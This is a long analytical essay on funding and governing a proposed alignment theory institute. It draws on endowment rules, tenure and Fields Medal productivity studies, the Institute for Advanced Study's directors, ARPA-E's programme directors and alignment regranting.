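Donors can shape an institute's work long after they have paid, because their terms bind the trustees. As the Institute for Advanced Study interprets New Jersey law, its trustees may spend as much of a restricted fund as is prudent, subject to the donor's written terms. They can't spend a fund for ancient history on computer science just because they now think computer science is more important.

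This could be an advantage for alignment theory. If MIRI's money had come in a fund restricted to agent foundations, its leaders would have needed consent from the donors or a court before spending it on policy. The restriction would have kept the theorists employed, but it would have been a mistake if the leaders were right about policy. The donor also has to guess how the field will develop. A gift for "agent foundations" might outlive the approach, while a gift for "AI safety" would permit the same change MIRI made. "Conceptual and mathematical research on advanced AI" would be a reasonable compromise, since it rules out campaigning and leaves the choice of theory open.

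Restrictions that trustees set themselves give less protection than restrictions set by outsiders. Nearly all of Perimeter's capital is restricted by its own board. In March 2025 the board's restrictions applied to C$459.1 million and outsiders' restrictions to C$13.8 million. Perimeter's directors are therefore freer from past donors than the trustees in Princeton are, though they depend more on present-day governments.

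Living donors matter too, since endowed institutes go on raising money. The Institute for Advanced Study received $60.9 million in private contributions and grants in the year to June 2025, and four donors supplied 31% of its contributions, compared with 44% from the top four the year before. Offending one of them could lose the Institute a large gift, but about three-quarters of that $60.9 million went into the endowment, so the loss would mostly slow the Institute's growth. At the Santa Fe Institute, where gifts pay for current work, losing a large donor could mean cutting staff.

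A founder who stays on the board has more direct influence. Jim and Marilyn Simons ran their foundation as chairman and president until 2021, when they appointed the astrophysicist David Spergel as president. They then became co-chairs of the board, and Marilyn Simons said in the Simons Foundation (2021) announcement that they would "remain close by". She has chaired the board since her husband's death in 2024. The foundation has no outside funder to satisfy, but its scientists still work for a board that a founder leads. Financial accounts don't show whether the founders ever overruled those scientists. A founder might well protect unpopular research that a committee would drop. But at a new institute, the founder's opinion of a line of theory could decide whether it continues, as a funder's opinion does with annual grants. Donors can reduce this risk by taking a minority of the board seats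 or none.

A fall in the markets can also force an institute to cut staff or spend a larger share of its endowment. If the $310 million endowment lost a quarter of its value, a payout rate of 4.84% would provide $11.25 million, enough for 22 theorists. To keep all 30, the trustees would have to pay out about 6.5% and hope for a recovery. The Institute for Advanced Study prepares for such falls by keeping $188.5 million, about three years of withdrawals, in cash and similar holdings. It can also borrow up to $80 million at short notice. It needs these reserves because hedge funds and private partnerships hold about 85% of its investments, and it can't withdraw much of that money quickly. In June 2025, eight of its smaller restricted funds were worth a total of $2.6 million less than the original gifts.

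Institutes without endowments are still exposed to the markets, because their donors own shares. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Santa Fe Institute got about two-thirds of its money from private sources and a third from government grants, according to Grant's *Santa Fe Institute hits hard times*. Its managers froze all salaries, postponed the renovation of a conference room and renegotiated what they paid visiting scientists and speakers. Geoffrey West, the director, called this a "preemptive strike" against a fall in donations and expected to keep scientific activity at about the same level. An endowment would also have lost value, but the trustees could have decided how fast to cut spending.

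### When the donor's money comes from AI

Some of the people best able to give $310 million to an alignment theory institute made their money from AI companies, and the institute's theorists might conclude that those companies should change or stop what they do. Mathematics institutes mostly don't have this problem.

If a company's founder endows the institute with shares in the company and the institute keeps them, its budget will rise and fall with the share price. A theorist who proves that the company's training methods can't be made safe would then be endangering her own salary. The trustees could remove most of this conflict of interest by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments, though shares in a private company may be hard to sell. A pledge leaves the institute less independent than a completed gift does, because an institute promised $31 million a year for ten years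 has a reason to avoid offending the founder throughout that time.

Selling the shares wouldn't remove subtler kinds of influence. The founder may choose the first director, and the director may hire people who share the founder's view of which problems are serious. The trustees may hope for a second gift. A topic can become unattractive without anyone giving an order, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an honest judgement that the topic was unpromising.

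There is little direct evidence on how much funding from AI companies or their founders affects a theory institute's independence. AI companies help fund the Alignment Project, but its grants are small and short, and UK AISI runs the competition. Independence would be harder to protect at an institute funded entirely by one AI fortune. It would at least need trustees with no stake in the donor's company, a gift paid in full at the start, and a rule that its theorists can publish without anyone's approval.

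### The strings on other money

A defender of endowments can reply that the alternatives all come with conditions too, and the record supports this. Governments require reports. Perimeter Institute moved the end of its financial year from July to March to match its government funders and avoid preparing two sets of reports, according to its *Summary of Operating Costs*. It must seek a new agreement with Ontario by 2027 and with the federal government by 2029. Companies pay for research that fits their plans. Small donors can lose interest from one year to the next, and a university department wants papers it knows how to judge.

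Endowments and grants differ mainly in when the funder has power. Someone who endows an institute has the most power before handing over the money, and most of the terms are in a document that a prospective employee can ask to read. After that, the donor can withhold further gifts but can't take back the first. A grant-maker has the same power again at every renewal. Researchers who know this may drop an awkward question before anyone objects to it. Endowed researchers probably do this less, although we can't confirm this from financial accounts.

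An endowment whose terms are set once may go on supporting an approach for decades after it has failed, whereas a grant-maker who learns of the failure can stop funding it. This is a serious drawback in a field as young as alignment theory, and a reason to keep the donor's terms broad.

An institute can have much of this independence without an endowment that covers all its costs, as long as it can refuse a funder and survive until it finds another. If both governments withdrew from Perimeter, it could replace their grants by paying out about 6.5% of its investments each year. That rate is probably too high to sustain indefinitely, but Perimeter could keep it up for many years while it looked for other support. Similarly, $100 million would support 30 theorists for more than six years with no other income. That reserve would let an institute turn down a grant whose conditions it disliked,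 and would cost the donor less than a third as much as a full endowment.

With either sum, though, it is the trustees who gain the freedom to refuse. They could still employ every theorist on a one-year contract.

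## Permanent posts, renewable terms and visitors

Admirers of the older institutes often praise their long appointments. "Long" can refer to security, duration or free time, and a researcher may have one without the others. A post is secure if it has no end date before retirement. Its duration is the number of years until the next decision on whether the researcher stays. Free time is time without teaching, administration or grant applications. A tenured professor who teaches four courses has security but little free time. A Member at the Institute for Advanced Study has plenty of free time but often has to leave after a year.

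### What each institution offers

The Institute for Advanced Study combines its 28 permanent posts with about 200 short stays a year by Members. It has no degree students, so neither the faculty nor the Members teach courses. According to the Science Philanthropy Alliance profile, Members get a stipend, an office, housing and administrative help, and afterwards return to professorships at their home institutions. Members with tenure keep the security of their university posts during their year free of teaching, but young Members without tenure have to spend part of that year looking for their next job.

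Perimeter's research faculty hold long-term posts much like those at a university, but without undergraduate teaching. Its associate faculty are shared with universities and still have duties there. Postdoctoral researchers usually come for three years.

The Santa Fe Institute doesn't offer tenure. On average it has 12 resident faculty, 17 postdoctoral fellows, more than 100 external faculty and 1,000 visitors a year, according to its 2025 call for fellows. The fellows can stay for up to three years, and the institute promises them freedom to pursue their own research agenda in its 2026 call. Some professors stay far longer. Tax filings collected by ProPublica list Geoffrey West, Sidney Redner and Cris Moore among the institute's best-paid employees in both 2015 and 2024. Their jobs were not guaranteed, and have lasted only because the institute kept raising money.

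The Simons Foundation mostly supports people who already have secure jobs. Its Investigator awards give theorists at universities five years of research money; the physicist Norman Yao, for example, holds one for 2023 to 2028. The Simons Foundation's *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025) announces another five years for a number of current Investigators, which gives some of them a decade of support. A separate programme, Simons Fellows, lets mathematicians extend a one-semester sabbatical from their university to a full year away from teaching and administration. The foundation received 154 applications for it in 2025 and made 50 awards. The foundation also employs researchers directly at the Flatiron Institute, where it generally advertises research fellowships of two years, with a third if the work goes well.

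| Post | Security | Years before the next decision | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study, permanent faculty | Until retirement | No further decision | Nearly all |
| Institute for Advanced Study, Member | Only from a home university | Often one | Nearly all |
| Perimeter, research faculty | Much like a university's | Long | Most |
| Perimeter, associate faculty | From the partner university | Long | Part of the year |
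| Santa Fe Institute, resident faculty | No tenure | Varies; some have stayed a decade or more | Most, apart from grant applications |
| Santa Fe Institute, postdoctoral fellow | None | Up to three | Most |
| Simons Investigator | From the home university | Five, sometimes ten | Depends on the university |
| Simons Fellow | From the home university | One | Nearly all |

Only the permanent faculty in Princeton clearly have all three. Everyone else depends on another employer for security, or does without it.

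### What economists do after tenure

Economists' standard argument for tenure is that it should lead to bolder work by removing the danger of losing one's job. An employer can't easily tell a failed attempt at something new from idleness, so a researcher who could lose her job will avoid trying new things. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, tested this argument on economists.

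The study began with everyone who worked in a top-50 American economics or finance department between 1996 and 2014, and kept the 980 people whose publications could be followed from five years before tenure to ten years after it. It counted their papers in 51 leading journals, dividing credit among co-authors, and called a paper a "homerun" if it was among the 10% most cited of its year.

Output peaked around the year of tenure. The number of papers fell by about 30% over the next two years and by another 15% over the following eight. Homeruns fell by 30% and then by another 35% over the same two periods. Ten years after tenure, the average economist was therefore publishing about 40% fewer papers and 55% fewer homeruns than in the tenure year. Papers in the least-cited tenth became more common.

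The early drop is weak evidence against tenure, because universities grant tenure just after a success and some decline would follow anyway. The later decline is harder to dismiss. Brogaard and colleagues checked whether age could explain it, and found that the peak came at about the time of tenure whether people got tenure in their fifth, sixth or seventh year. Committee work might explain a fall in the number of papers, but the number of weak papers rose, and a busy professor would presumably drop weak projects first. After tenure, economists were no more likely to work with new co-authors or publish in new subject areas. The same later declines of 15% and 35% appeared among people who began their careers at ten elite departments and in a group whose papers had all had at least ten years to attract citations.

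Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take fewer risks once they have tenure, but their figures don't quite support this. Someone who takes fewer risks should have fewer failures as well as fewer successes, and these economists had more failures. Either a general fall in quality or a move to bolder projects that mostly didn't work out would produce this pattern.

A larger study at least partly supports the second explanation. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 12,000 researchers in 15 disciplines. After tenure, their work became more novel, but they produced fewer highly cited papers. Publication rates stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry and fell substantially in fields without laboratories, including mathematics. One possible reason is that laboratory heads must keep winning grants to pay their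 teams, whereas mathematicians can publish less without putting anyone out of work. Alignment theorists would be in the same position as mathematicians.

Both studies are limited as evidence about a theory institute. A university puts young professors under pressure for several years and then removes it, so the fall after tenure partly reflects how hard they worked to get it. An institute that gives permanent posts to established people, like the one in Princeton, does not create that temporary peak in effort. Tenured professors also continue to teach and often take on more administration, so neither study shows the effect of combining job security with free time.

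The studies suggest that a founder shouldn't expect permanent posts to produce more successes per theorist. Such posts may produce more attempts at something new. That could be worthwhile for a question such as what it means for a system to have a goal, since one success would be worth many papers that nobody cites. But a founder who wants this has to be willing to fund many failures.

### Mathematicians after a Fields Medal

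A Fields Medal comes with only about $15,000, but the winner can expect better job offers, easier funding and freedom to choose almost any topic. Most mathematicians of this rank already have secure jobs, so the medal mainly adds fame and opportunity.

Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared 47 Fields medalists with 43 "contenders" of similar ability. They chose the contenders from the winners of six other major mathematics prizes, keeping those whose early work was cited most. The comparison works because luck plays a part in who gets the medal, which goes to two, three or four mathematicians under about 40 every four years. Oded Schramm, for example, missed the age limit for the 2002 medal by three weeks.

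Up to the age of 39, the medalists and the contenders each published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners published 0.9 to 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison, a drop of roughly 20%. Their yearly chance of writing work in the top 0.5% by citations fell by 15.6 percentage points relative to the contenders. They also took on fewer students.

About half of the drop in papers came from medalists trying unfamiliar fields, often outside pure mathematics. Papers in a new field take longer to write. An institute working on alignment theory would need some mathematicians to make the same kind of move. A number theorist who spends three years learning enough about neural networks to prove something useful would look unproductive in a count of papers.

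The study can't show whether the explorations were worth the time. Its citation counts cover a limited set of journals, most of them mathematical, and leave out citations from before 2000, so they may undervalue work that other fields used. The groups are also small, and prizes may have different effects elsewhere. Borjas and Doran cite a study of the John Bates Clark Medal, a leading prize for economists, which found that winners became more productive. They suspect that the medal committee can see who has promising work under way, which would make the medal's effect look larger than it is.

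### The complaint that freedom makes scientists sterile

The mathematician Richard Hamming, who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, was harsher about the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In a 1986 talk, published as *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), he said that it "has ruined more good scientists than any institution has created". He was comparing scientists' work before and after they arrived, which in his view went from superb to only good.

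That comparison is open to the same objection as the early drop after tenure. The Institute appoints people just after their best work, which most of them would have found hard to repeat anywhere. Hamming did not compare them with equally good scientists who stayed at universities.

Hamming blamed fame more than free time. He thought a scientist who has done something great gets put on committees and starts to feel that small problems are beneath him, though great results usually grow out of small ones. He believed this had happened to two of his colleagues at Bell Labs, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Walter Brattain, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. By his own account, then, the trouble could occur outside Princeton too. The results on Fields medalists give his explanation some support, since the winners' output fell while equally able contenders' output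 didn't. They fit less well with the idea that famous people cling to great problems, because many medalists moved on to explore other topics.

Hamming also argued that comfortable conditions can do harm. Bell Labs wouldn't give him enough programmers, which led him to work on making computers write programs themselves. He recalled that the physics laboratory in Cambridge did some of its best work in what were practically shacks. These examples are subject to selection bias, because people rarely tell stories about scientists who achieved nothing in poor conditions.

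*Hamming's talk*, an online summary of the lecture, mentions that the physicist Richard Feynman had a similar opinion of the Institute. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, Feynman blames free time. He was at Princeton University in the 1940s and pitied the scholars nearby who had no classes or obligations. He thought that when they ran out of ideas, they had nothing to do but feel guilty. He also thought they lacked students to ask awkward questions and had too little contact with experimenters. Feynman valued teaching because it let him feel useful in the weeks when his research made no progress.

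A defender of the Institute can point to its Members, a mix of postdoctoral researchers and senior scholars that changes each year and outnumbers the permanent professors seven to one. They bring problems from elsewhere, and the younger ones may ask the questions that Feynman's students asked. The Members themselves are unlikely to run out of ideas, because most return to teaching within a year or two.

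Hamming's habits support this defence. He ate lunch with the physicists at Bell Labs because he was no longer learning much from the mathematicians. When a Nobel Prize and promotions took the best physicists away, he moved to the chemists' table. Bell Labs was large enough that he could find new people to learn from in the same dining hall, but an institute with thirty theorists from one field would have to bring them in from outside.

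Visitors address only part of the complaint. They can't stop a famous professor from despising small problems, and pure theorists who visit other pure theorists don't provide contact with experiment. A fair test of Hamming's claim would follow the permanent professors and equally distinguished scholars who stayed at universities, much as Borjas and Doran did with medalists. Without such a test, there is only a weak case that the Institute ruins people or that its visitors prevent this.

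Feynman's worry about the weeks with no ideas seems the most relevant to alignment. A mathematician stuck on a conjecture can usually prove and publish a smaller result, but someone stuck on the definition of a goal may not know whether any smaller result would help. An institute could offer such people the chance to teach or supervise, or to spend a day a week with a group that runs experiments. It should probably make this optional, since plenty of researchers took up theory to get away from other duties.

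### Whether permanent posts tie an institute to a failing idea

Broad donor terms would let an institute drop a failed approach, but a founder may worry that permanent posts would still leave it full of people attached to that approach.

Permanent posts would make the institute's staff slow to change. If 30 theorists hold permanent posts and stay for 30 years on average, there will be about one vacancy a year, and ten years after an approach has failed, two-thirds of its original supporters will still be there. If the theorists instead had five-year terms that were not renewed, there would be six vacancies a year, and the whole staff could change in five years. A mistaken permanent appointment would also be expensive. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier, one theorist costs $15 million over 30 years, before inflation.

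However, a permanent post commits the institute to a person, who can change her mind. The Fields medalists moved into unfamiliar subjects more often after the medal had secured their reputations. A theorist on a five-year term has a reason to stay with her existing approach. If she concludes in the fourth year that it is hopeless, she has to tell the people who will decide on her renewal that she has produced little. It would be safer for her to publish a minor extension of the approach and keep quiet about her doubts. A permanent post makes it less risky to admit such doubts, which is perhaps the best argument for permanence in a field with so many untested ideas.

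A permanent post doesn't guarantee honesty. People defend old ideas out of pride as well as fear, and permanent professors who help choose their successors can pass an approach on to another generation. The studies of tenure don't measure how readily people abandon failed work, so a founder has to choose between the two risks without much evidence.

A mix of permanent and fixed-term posts would limit both problems. If the institute gave eight people permanent posts and the other 22 five-year terms, it would have four or five vacancies a year, enough to bring in a new approach fairly quickly. The permanent staff would cost about a quarter of the budget. The institute could favour range over loyalty to one school of thought by reserving the permanent posts for people who have already dropped an idea of their own or made progress on more than one.

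The details of the terms matter as much as their length. If the institute reviews a five-year post at the end of the third year and then either extends it by five years or lets it run out, the theorist always has at least two years' notice. Abram Demski, who was looking for funding within weeks of leaving MIRI, had no such protection. Reviewers could also ask what a theorist has learned from approaches that failed. Some evidence from biology supports long terms with forgiving reviews, as Howard Hughes investigators have been compared favourably with government grantees.

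Five years may still be too short for someone at the start of a career. A postdoctoral fellow in Santa Fe on a three-year term must apply for jobs in the third year, which leaves about two years for uninterrupted work. That is no longer than the longest grant the Alignment Project usually recommends. An institute that wants young people to attempt hard definitions would have to offer them at least five years, or promise to help them move to another field if the attempt fails.

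### Competing with pay at AI companies

The Santa Fe Institute's filing for 2024 lists five professors, who earned between $187,529 and $292,350, or about $225,000 on average. The filing names only the best-paid staff, so the institute's other professors probably earned less. One of the five, Melanie Mitchell, works on AI and earned $231,089. These are good academic salaries in an expensive small city, but AI companies can pay far more.

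How much more a company would pay depends on the person. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a rival's offers to a few sought-after people, so the figure is weak evidence of what a company would pay a specialist in the theory of agency. But even an ordinary senior researcher's pay package can include shares that have risen many times in value.

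Matching such offers would be very expensive for an endowed institute. At the Princeton spending rate, paying 30 theorists an extra $100,000 a year each takes another $62 million of capital. If a company offers $1 million a year and the institute had planned to pay $225,000, matching the offer for all 30 would take $480 million on top of the original $310 million.

Offering tenure may not help an institute much in hiring alignment researchers at lower salaries. Economists have long suggested that employers can pay less if they offer tenure, because people value security. But a researcher who saves $500,000 a year at an AI company for five years will have $2.5 million, which provides $100,000 a year without any employer at a payout of 4%. A permanent post would be worth less to her than to a new graduate with debts.

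Free time and good colleagues are harder to buy. Early in his career Hamming could have moved to an aircraft company that would have given him all the programmers he wanted, but he stayed at Bell Labs because the exciting people were there. Some theorists would make a similar choice, especially if a company would let them work on their own questions for only part of the week. Others believe that working inside a company is wrong, or that their results will be used only if they work inside one, and a modest raise won't change either view.

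Companies compete hardest for people who can train large models, so a theorist with those skills gives up a great deal by joining an institute. Someone whose best work is on the logic of agents gets fewer offers from companies. An institute could therefore recruit many theorists at academic salaries and still miss those who best understand current systems. It might pay a few of these people more, which would cause some resentment, or invite them for a year while they keep their jobs.

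### Who would come to visit

A new institute with ten permanent theorists would need about 70 visitors a year to match Princeton's ratio of Members to faculty. Mathematics has thousands of professors to invite, but the main groups in alignment theory are small, and their staff can't all be away visiting. The institute would also weaken the field if it took most of their staff.

Most visitors would therefore have to come from neighbouring subjects. The Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications, which shows that many academics will consider the topic when there is money for it. The Simons Fellows programme is a cheap model for bringing them in. The home university pays for one semester of a sabbatical and keeps the professor's job open, and the institute pays for the other semester. If half a year's salary is $100,000, 20 such visitors would cost $2 million a year and need an endowment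 of about $41 million.

A sabbatical may be too short for a newcomer. An economist or a probabilist who has never worked on alignment could spend most of the year learning which problems are open and which solutions have already failed, whereas a number theorist visiting Princeton can start work on the first day. In *Resident faculty positions* (2011), the Santa Fe Institute sought sabbatical visitors who could stay for up to two years, which would suit alignment better. Alternatively, an institute could bring the same people back for repeated short stays. Santa Fe's external faculty do this while keeping their jobs elsewhere, so they don't have to start again each time and the institute doesn't have to pay them a full salary.

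Researchers from AI companies would be especially useful visitors, because they could supply the contact with experiment that Feynman found missing. A theorist who has assumed that training behaves in a certain way could ask someone who has watched training runs whether it does. Company staff can't always answer, since much of what they know is confidential. A company might also send people partly to influence what the institute studies, so short visits from several companies would be safer than a standing arrangement with one.

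Doctoral students and recent graduates could ask some of the questions that Feynman relied on. They also have the most to gain from a year's visit, because it lets them and the institute find out whether a longer post would work. They need more supervision than professors do, which would take up some of the permanent staff's free time, but Feynman would have considered that good for the staff.

With 70 visitors a year, the institute would make far more decisions about visitors than about permanent staff, and those decisions would strongly influence which ideas are considered.

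## How much a director decides

At the Institute for Advanced Study, the faculty selects the visiting scholars, called Members, and sets the themes each school works on (Institute for Advanced Study, 2010). The director therefore has little control over the largest group of scholars there.

A director can have discretion over appointments, research fields, small sums of money and the institute's strategy, but may be free in one of these areas and nearly powerless in another. Trustees can refuse an appointment, professors can vote against it, outside reviewers can criticise it and donors can decline to pay for it.

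### Who holds the power today

The by-laws of the Institute for Advanced Study give the director "general supervision" of its academic side. Carl Kaysen, director from 1966 to 1976, explained what this meant in practice in the Institute's *Report of the Director* (1976). For every permanent appointment, he had to persuade the trustees that the field was important enough to attract excellent Members and that scholars elsewhere respected the candidate. He also had to represent the faculty's views fairly, and the trustees made the final decision. The director has some say over short stays too. The Institute's *Growth in Discovery* (2025) mentions a scholar who was a "Director's Visitor" from 2022 to 2024.

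At the Perimeter Institute, Marcela Carena, the executive director, and Michael Serbinis, who leads the board, have to agree on a strategy that two governments will keep funding. The Santa Fe Institute has a president, a board of trustees and no tenure. Its president can therefore change the resident staff faster than a director in Princeton could, but has to find donors to pay most of the salaries. The president of the Simons Foundation answers to its founder-led board, but each centre of the foundation's Flatiron Institute has its own director, who makes many of the hiring decisions for scientists there.

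### Flexner's appointments and the revolt against him

Abraham Flexner had the most freedom before the Institute existed. In 1929 Louis Bamberger and his sister wanted to found a medical school in Newark. Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study, 1930-1950* describes how their two advisers visited Flexner, an authority on medical education, that December. He told them that Newark had no university and no suitable hospital, and gave them a chapter of his forthcoming book on what a modern university should be. For years he had tried to get Johns Hopkins University to give up undergraduate teaching, but the plan failed, partly for lack of money. The Bambergers had no faculty that could object, and their advisers gave Flexner the impression that they had about $30 million.

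Flexner began to share his power once he had hired professors. In early 1933, only a few months after the Institute announced its first professors, he told the mathematician Oswald Veblen that he would ask the trustees for $5,000 for Veblen to spend on "minor appointments". A note in the *Beatrice Stern research files* suggests that this established the School of Mathematics' right to choose its own short-term members.

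Flexner gave up less control over permanent posts in the newer schools. He also avoided officially recording some decisions that had gone against him, such as those on salary scales and retirement benefits. Stern thinks he probably hoped to reverse them later. His habit of settling things in private became dangerous when he appointed two economists, Walter Stewart and Robert Warren, without consulting the professors. Several of them, including Einstein, demanded a voice in appointments, and some wanted him to go.

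The professors couldn't dismiss Flexner, so they needed allies among the trustees. Herbert Maass, one of the two advisers who had called on Flexner in 1929, was by then a trustee and worked closely with him well into 1938. According to Stern's research files, the two fell out in late 1938 or early 1939, before Maass took up the rebels' cause. Flexner resigned in 1939. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Dr. Abraham Flexner Lauded for Services to Higher Education* reported that he did so on a doctor's advice and mentioned no revolt. He was in his seventies, so his health may have been part of the reason.

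Flexner's successor was Frank Aydelotte, a founding trustee with close ties to him. Many people had already seen Aydelotte as Flexner's chosen heir, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *The Forgotten Director*. The rebels had removed Flexner without overturning his plan for the Institute, but under Aydelotte the Institute did get a procedure for appointing professors.

Flexner's discretion only partly explains the Institute's early success. He recruited Einstein, John von Neumann and Hermann Weyl within a few years, but Veblen guided him in mathematics, and the Nazis were driving scholars out of Europe just as he had posts to offer. Kaysen's report attributes the "instant success" of Flexner's experiment to that "tragic turn of history". A committee with the same money might have hired many of the same people, though perhaps not as fast.

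### Oppenheimer's fund

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director from 1947 to 1966, had a fund for inviting people from outside the Institute's usual fields. The poet T. S. Eliot was one of his guests, in 1948. A mathematics faculty would hardly have chosen Eliot, but it had little reason to object, because his post was temporary.

Oppenheimer consulted the professors about permanent posts. According to Stern's research files, the faculty considered the historian Ernst Kantorowicz at a special lunch in December 1950, discussed the mathematician Hassler Whitney the following April and approved him in May. The faculty files contain no minutes for several of these meetings. Working without minutes may have been fine among colleagues who trusted each other, but Kaysen reported that by the time he arrived in 1966, Aydelotte's procedure for choosing professors had broken down.

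### The dispute over Robert Bellah

The trustees hired Kaysen, an economist, to extend the Institute's work to the problems of contemporary society. He invited four visiting social scientists in 1968, and in 1970 made the anthropologist Clifford Geertz the first professor in the new programme. No professor voted against Geertz. Kaysen also raised money for the programme, including $1.5 million from the Ford Foundation on condition that he raise another $2 million elsewhere, so the new posts took less from the older schools' budgets than they might have.

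Kaysen proposed Robert Bellah, a sociologist of religion at Berkeley. The faculty voted 14 to 6 against Bellah, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Kaysen Cancels Kennedy School Godkin Series* (1973). Professors of history and natural science said his work fell below the Institute's standard. Kaysen replied that they had no jurisdiction, since Bellah would belong to a new department. Kaysen then took the matter to the trustees, who backed him, according to *Kaysen Named Lecturer Again After 1973* (1975).

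The professors didn't object to social science itself. The meeting that rejected Bellah also voted 15 to 2, with 6 abstentions, for a strong programme in the field, as Setton and Thompson, two of the Institute's historians, pointed out in a joint letter with colleagues. But Geertz was the only professor in the programme, so scholars from other fields had to decide whether its second professor was good enough. Edwin Reischauer of Harvard, one of five outside scholars the Institute had asked for their opinions, praised Bellah and told The Harvard Crimson, in *Membership Dispute Divides Institute for Advanced Study*, that nobody at Harvard would let a natural scientist judge a sociologist.

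The Institute offered Bellah the post in February 1973. A majority of the faculty called for an outside evaluation of Kaysen, and 17 of the 27 professors publicly said they had lost confidence in him. Bellah eventually declined the post, for what Kaysen called personal reasons. The chairman of the trustees, J. Richardson Dilworth, produced a report on the conflict, and he and Kaysen wrote a memo to the faculty to accompany it (Dilworth and Kaysen, 1973, *Institute for Advanced Study Board of Trustees memo regarding the Dilworth Report*). A joint committee of trustees and professors then discussed how to choose a director and what the director's duties should be, and by November 1974 the trustees had a paper on academic governance (Institute for Advanced Study, 1974).

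Kaysen did get his school. The economist Albert Hirschman joined it in 1974, and it remains one of the Institute's four schools. So a director with the trustees' support and outside money could open a field even after losing the confidence of most of his professors. It is less clear whether he needed to fight over Bellah, since most of the faculty had supported the programme and might have voted for another candidate.

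### Perimeter's changing fields

The Perimeter Institute began with a short list of subjects, including quantum gravity, string theory, quantum information and the foundations of quantum physics. Howard Burton was its first director. Neil Turok, a cosmologist, led it from 2008 to 2019, and under him it expanded in cosmology and quantum materials theory. The string theorist Robert Myers came next, and Carena, a particle physicist, took over in November 2024. Her message in the institute's annual report mentions work on understanding the "black box" of artificial intelligence.

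These dates don't prove that the directors chose the new fields. Research on quantum materials grew more active everywhere in those years, and professors usually have a large say in hiring their colleagues. Perimeter was also growing, so it could add a field without closing another, which makes a director's strategy much easier to accept.

### What happens when one person can overrule the reviewers

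The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, offers a better test than histories of directors, which can't show what a committee would have chosen instead. Outside experts score every full proposal, but a programme director, a technical specialist, recommends which ones to fund and can ignore the scores. The agency's head nearly always agrees. The law explicitly gives programme directors this discretion, and they serve renewable three-year terms, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

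In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. Reviewers, typically three per proposal, had scored them from 1 to 5 for impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. To see what reviewers alone would have funded, they ranked the proposals in each programme by average score and set a cutoff at the number the programme director had picked. If a director had picked nine, for example, they called any of those nine that ranked below ninth place "promoted".

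Of 165 finished projects, 55% were promoted. Random selection would have produced about 69%, so the programme directors took some account of the reviewers. Each extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the directors had just taken the highest averages.

Among proposals with the same average score, they also tended to choose those with a wider spread of scores. This result was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, but a related one became stronger. A high score from one enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal and a low score from another did it no measurable harm, whereas a committee that averages scores gives both equal weight.

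Proposals that reviewers called "creative" were selected more often than their scores predicted. This is weaker evidence that directors favour new ideas, because the word appeared in only 2% of reviews and Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words, so one might have stood out by luck. In interviews, programme directors said they departed from the scores because they wanted several approaches to the same technical target, and a reviewer who had read only a few proposals couldn't know which approaches were missing.

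The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. Of all 165 projects, 45% produced a publication and 42% a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney compared projects of similar size in the same programme and found that those promoted from a low average score were not significantly more or less likely to produce either. However, projects with at least one very critical reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

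With only 165 projects, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. For publications, the estimate is consistent with promoted projects doing anywhere from 20 points worse to 9 points better. Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected would have turned out. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E, as the paper discloses. The study is good evidence that individuals choose differently from a panel of reviewers, and it gives no sign that their choices made early results much worse. It can't yet show that they choose better, because the aim was to transform energy technology, which would take decades.

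ARPA-E's programme directors also had an easier job than the head of a theory institute. One programme wanted electric-car batteries that cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, at a time when they typically cost $800 to $1,200, so anyone could see whether a project had succeeded. The average project lasted less than three years, whereas a director who gives an alignment theorist a permanent post may be committing the institute for 30 years.

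### Regranting in alignment

The closest existing practice in alignment is regranting, in which a donor gives one person a budget to give away as they think best. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, works this way. One of its regrantors, Ryan Kidd, helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he explains why he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a nonprofit that brings academics from other fields into AI safety.

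Kidd thought PIBBSS supported "blue sky" research that large funders had been moving away from, and that might matter a great deal if the main approaches to alignment failed. He worried most that PIBBSS would turn to more conventional work. He admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate speculative research and preferred to rely on the judgement of the people at PIBBSS. He also hadn't examined how they selected applicants. He gave the minimum the project would accept, partly to give other donors time to consider it.

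Like an ARPA-E programme director, Kidd could back something without getting a panel to agree, but he was passing the hard choice to somebody else. In the discussion below his post, Lucas Teixeira, the research director of PIBBSS, described two ways PIBBSS makes that choice. Its choice of affiliates follows his taste and that of a small team fairly closely, and he called this the "lower variance" programme. For its summer fellowship, a committee screens the applicants and individual mentors make the final decisions, a process PIBBSS designed to produce more varied results.

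The ARPA-E findings need qualifying for a small institute with one powerful director. One person with a free hand may choose odder projects than a committee would, but the projects will tend to be odd in the same way. ARPA-E got its variety from many programme directors, whose decisions in the study covered 33 technical programmes. An institute with one such director might end up with less variety than it would under a committee.

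### Bostrom and the problem of rival schools

The former visitor who thought the Future of Humanity Institute depended on Nick Bostrom's research taste described how Bostrom would cut short a seminar that had wandered into something unimportant, and how others learned to do the same. Bostrom also turned away people who would have added a little but not enough, and his ideas attracted visitors who wanted to talk to him. Only turning people away needs formal power. A respected senior researcher could do the rest without controlling money or running the institute.

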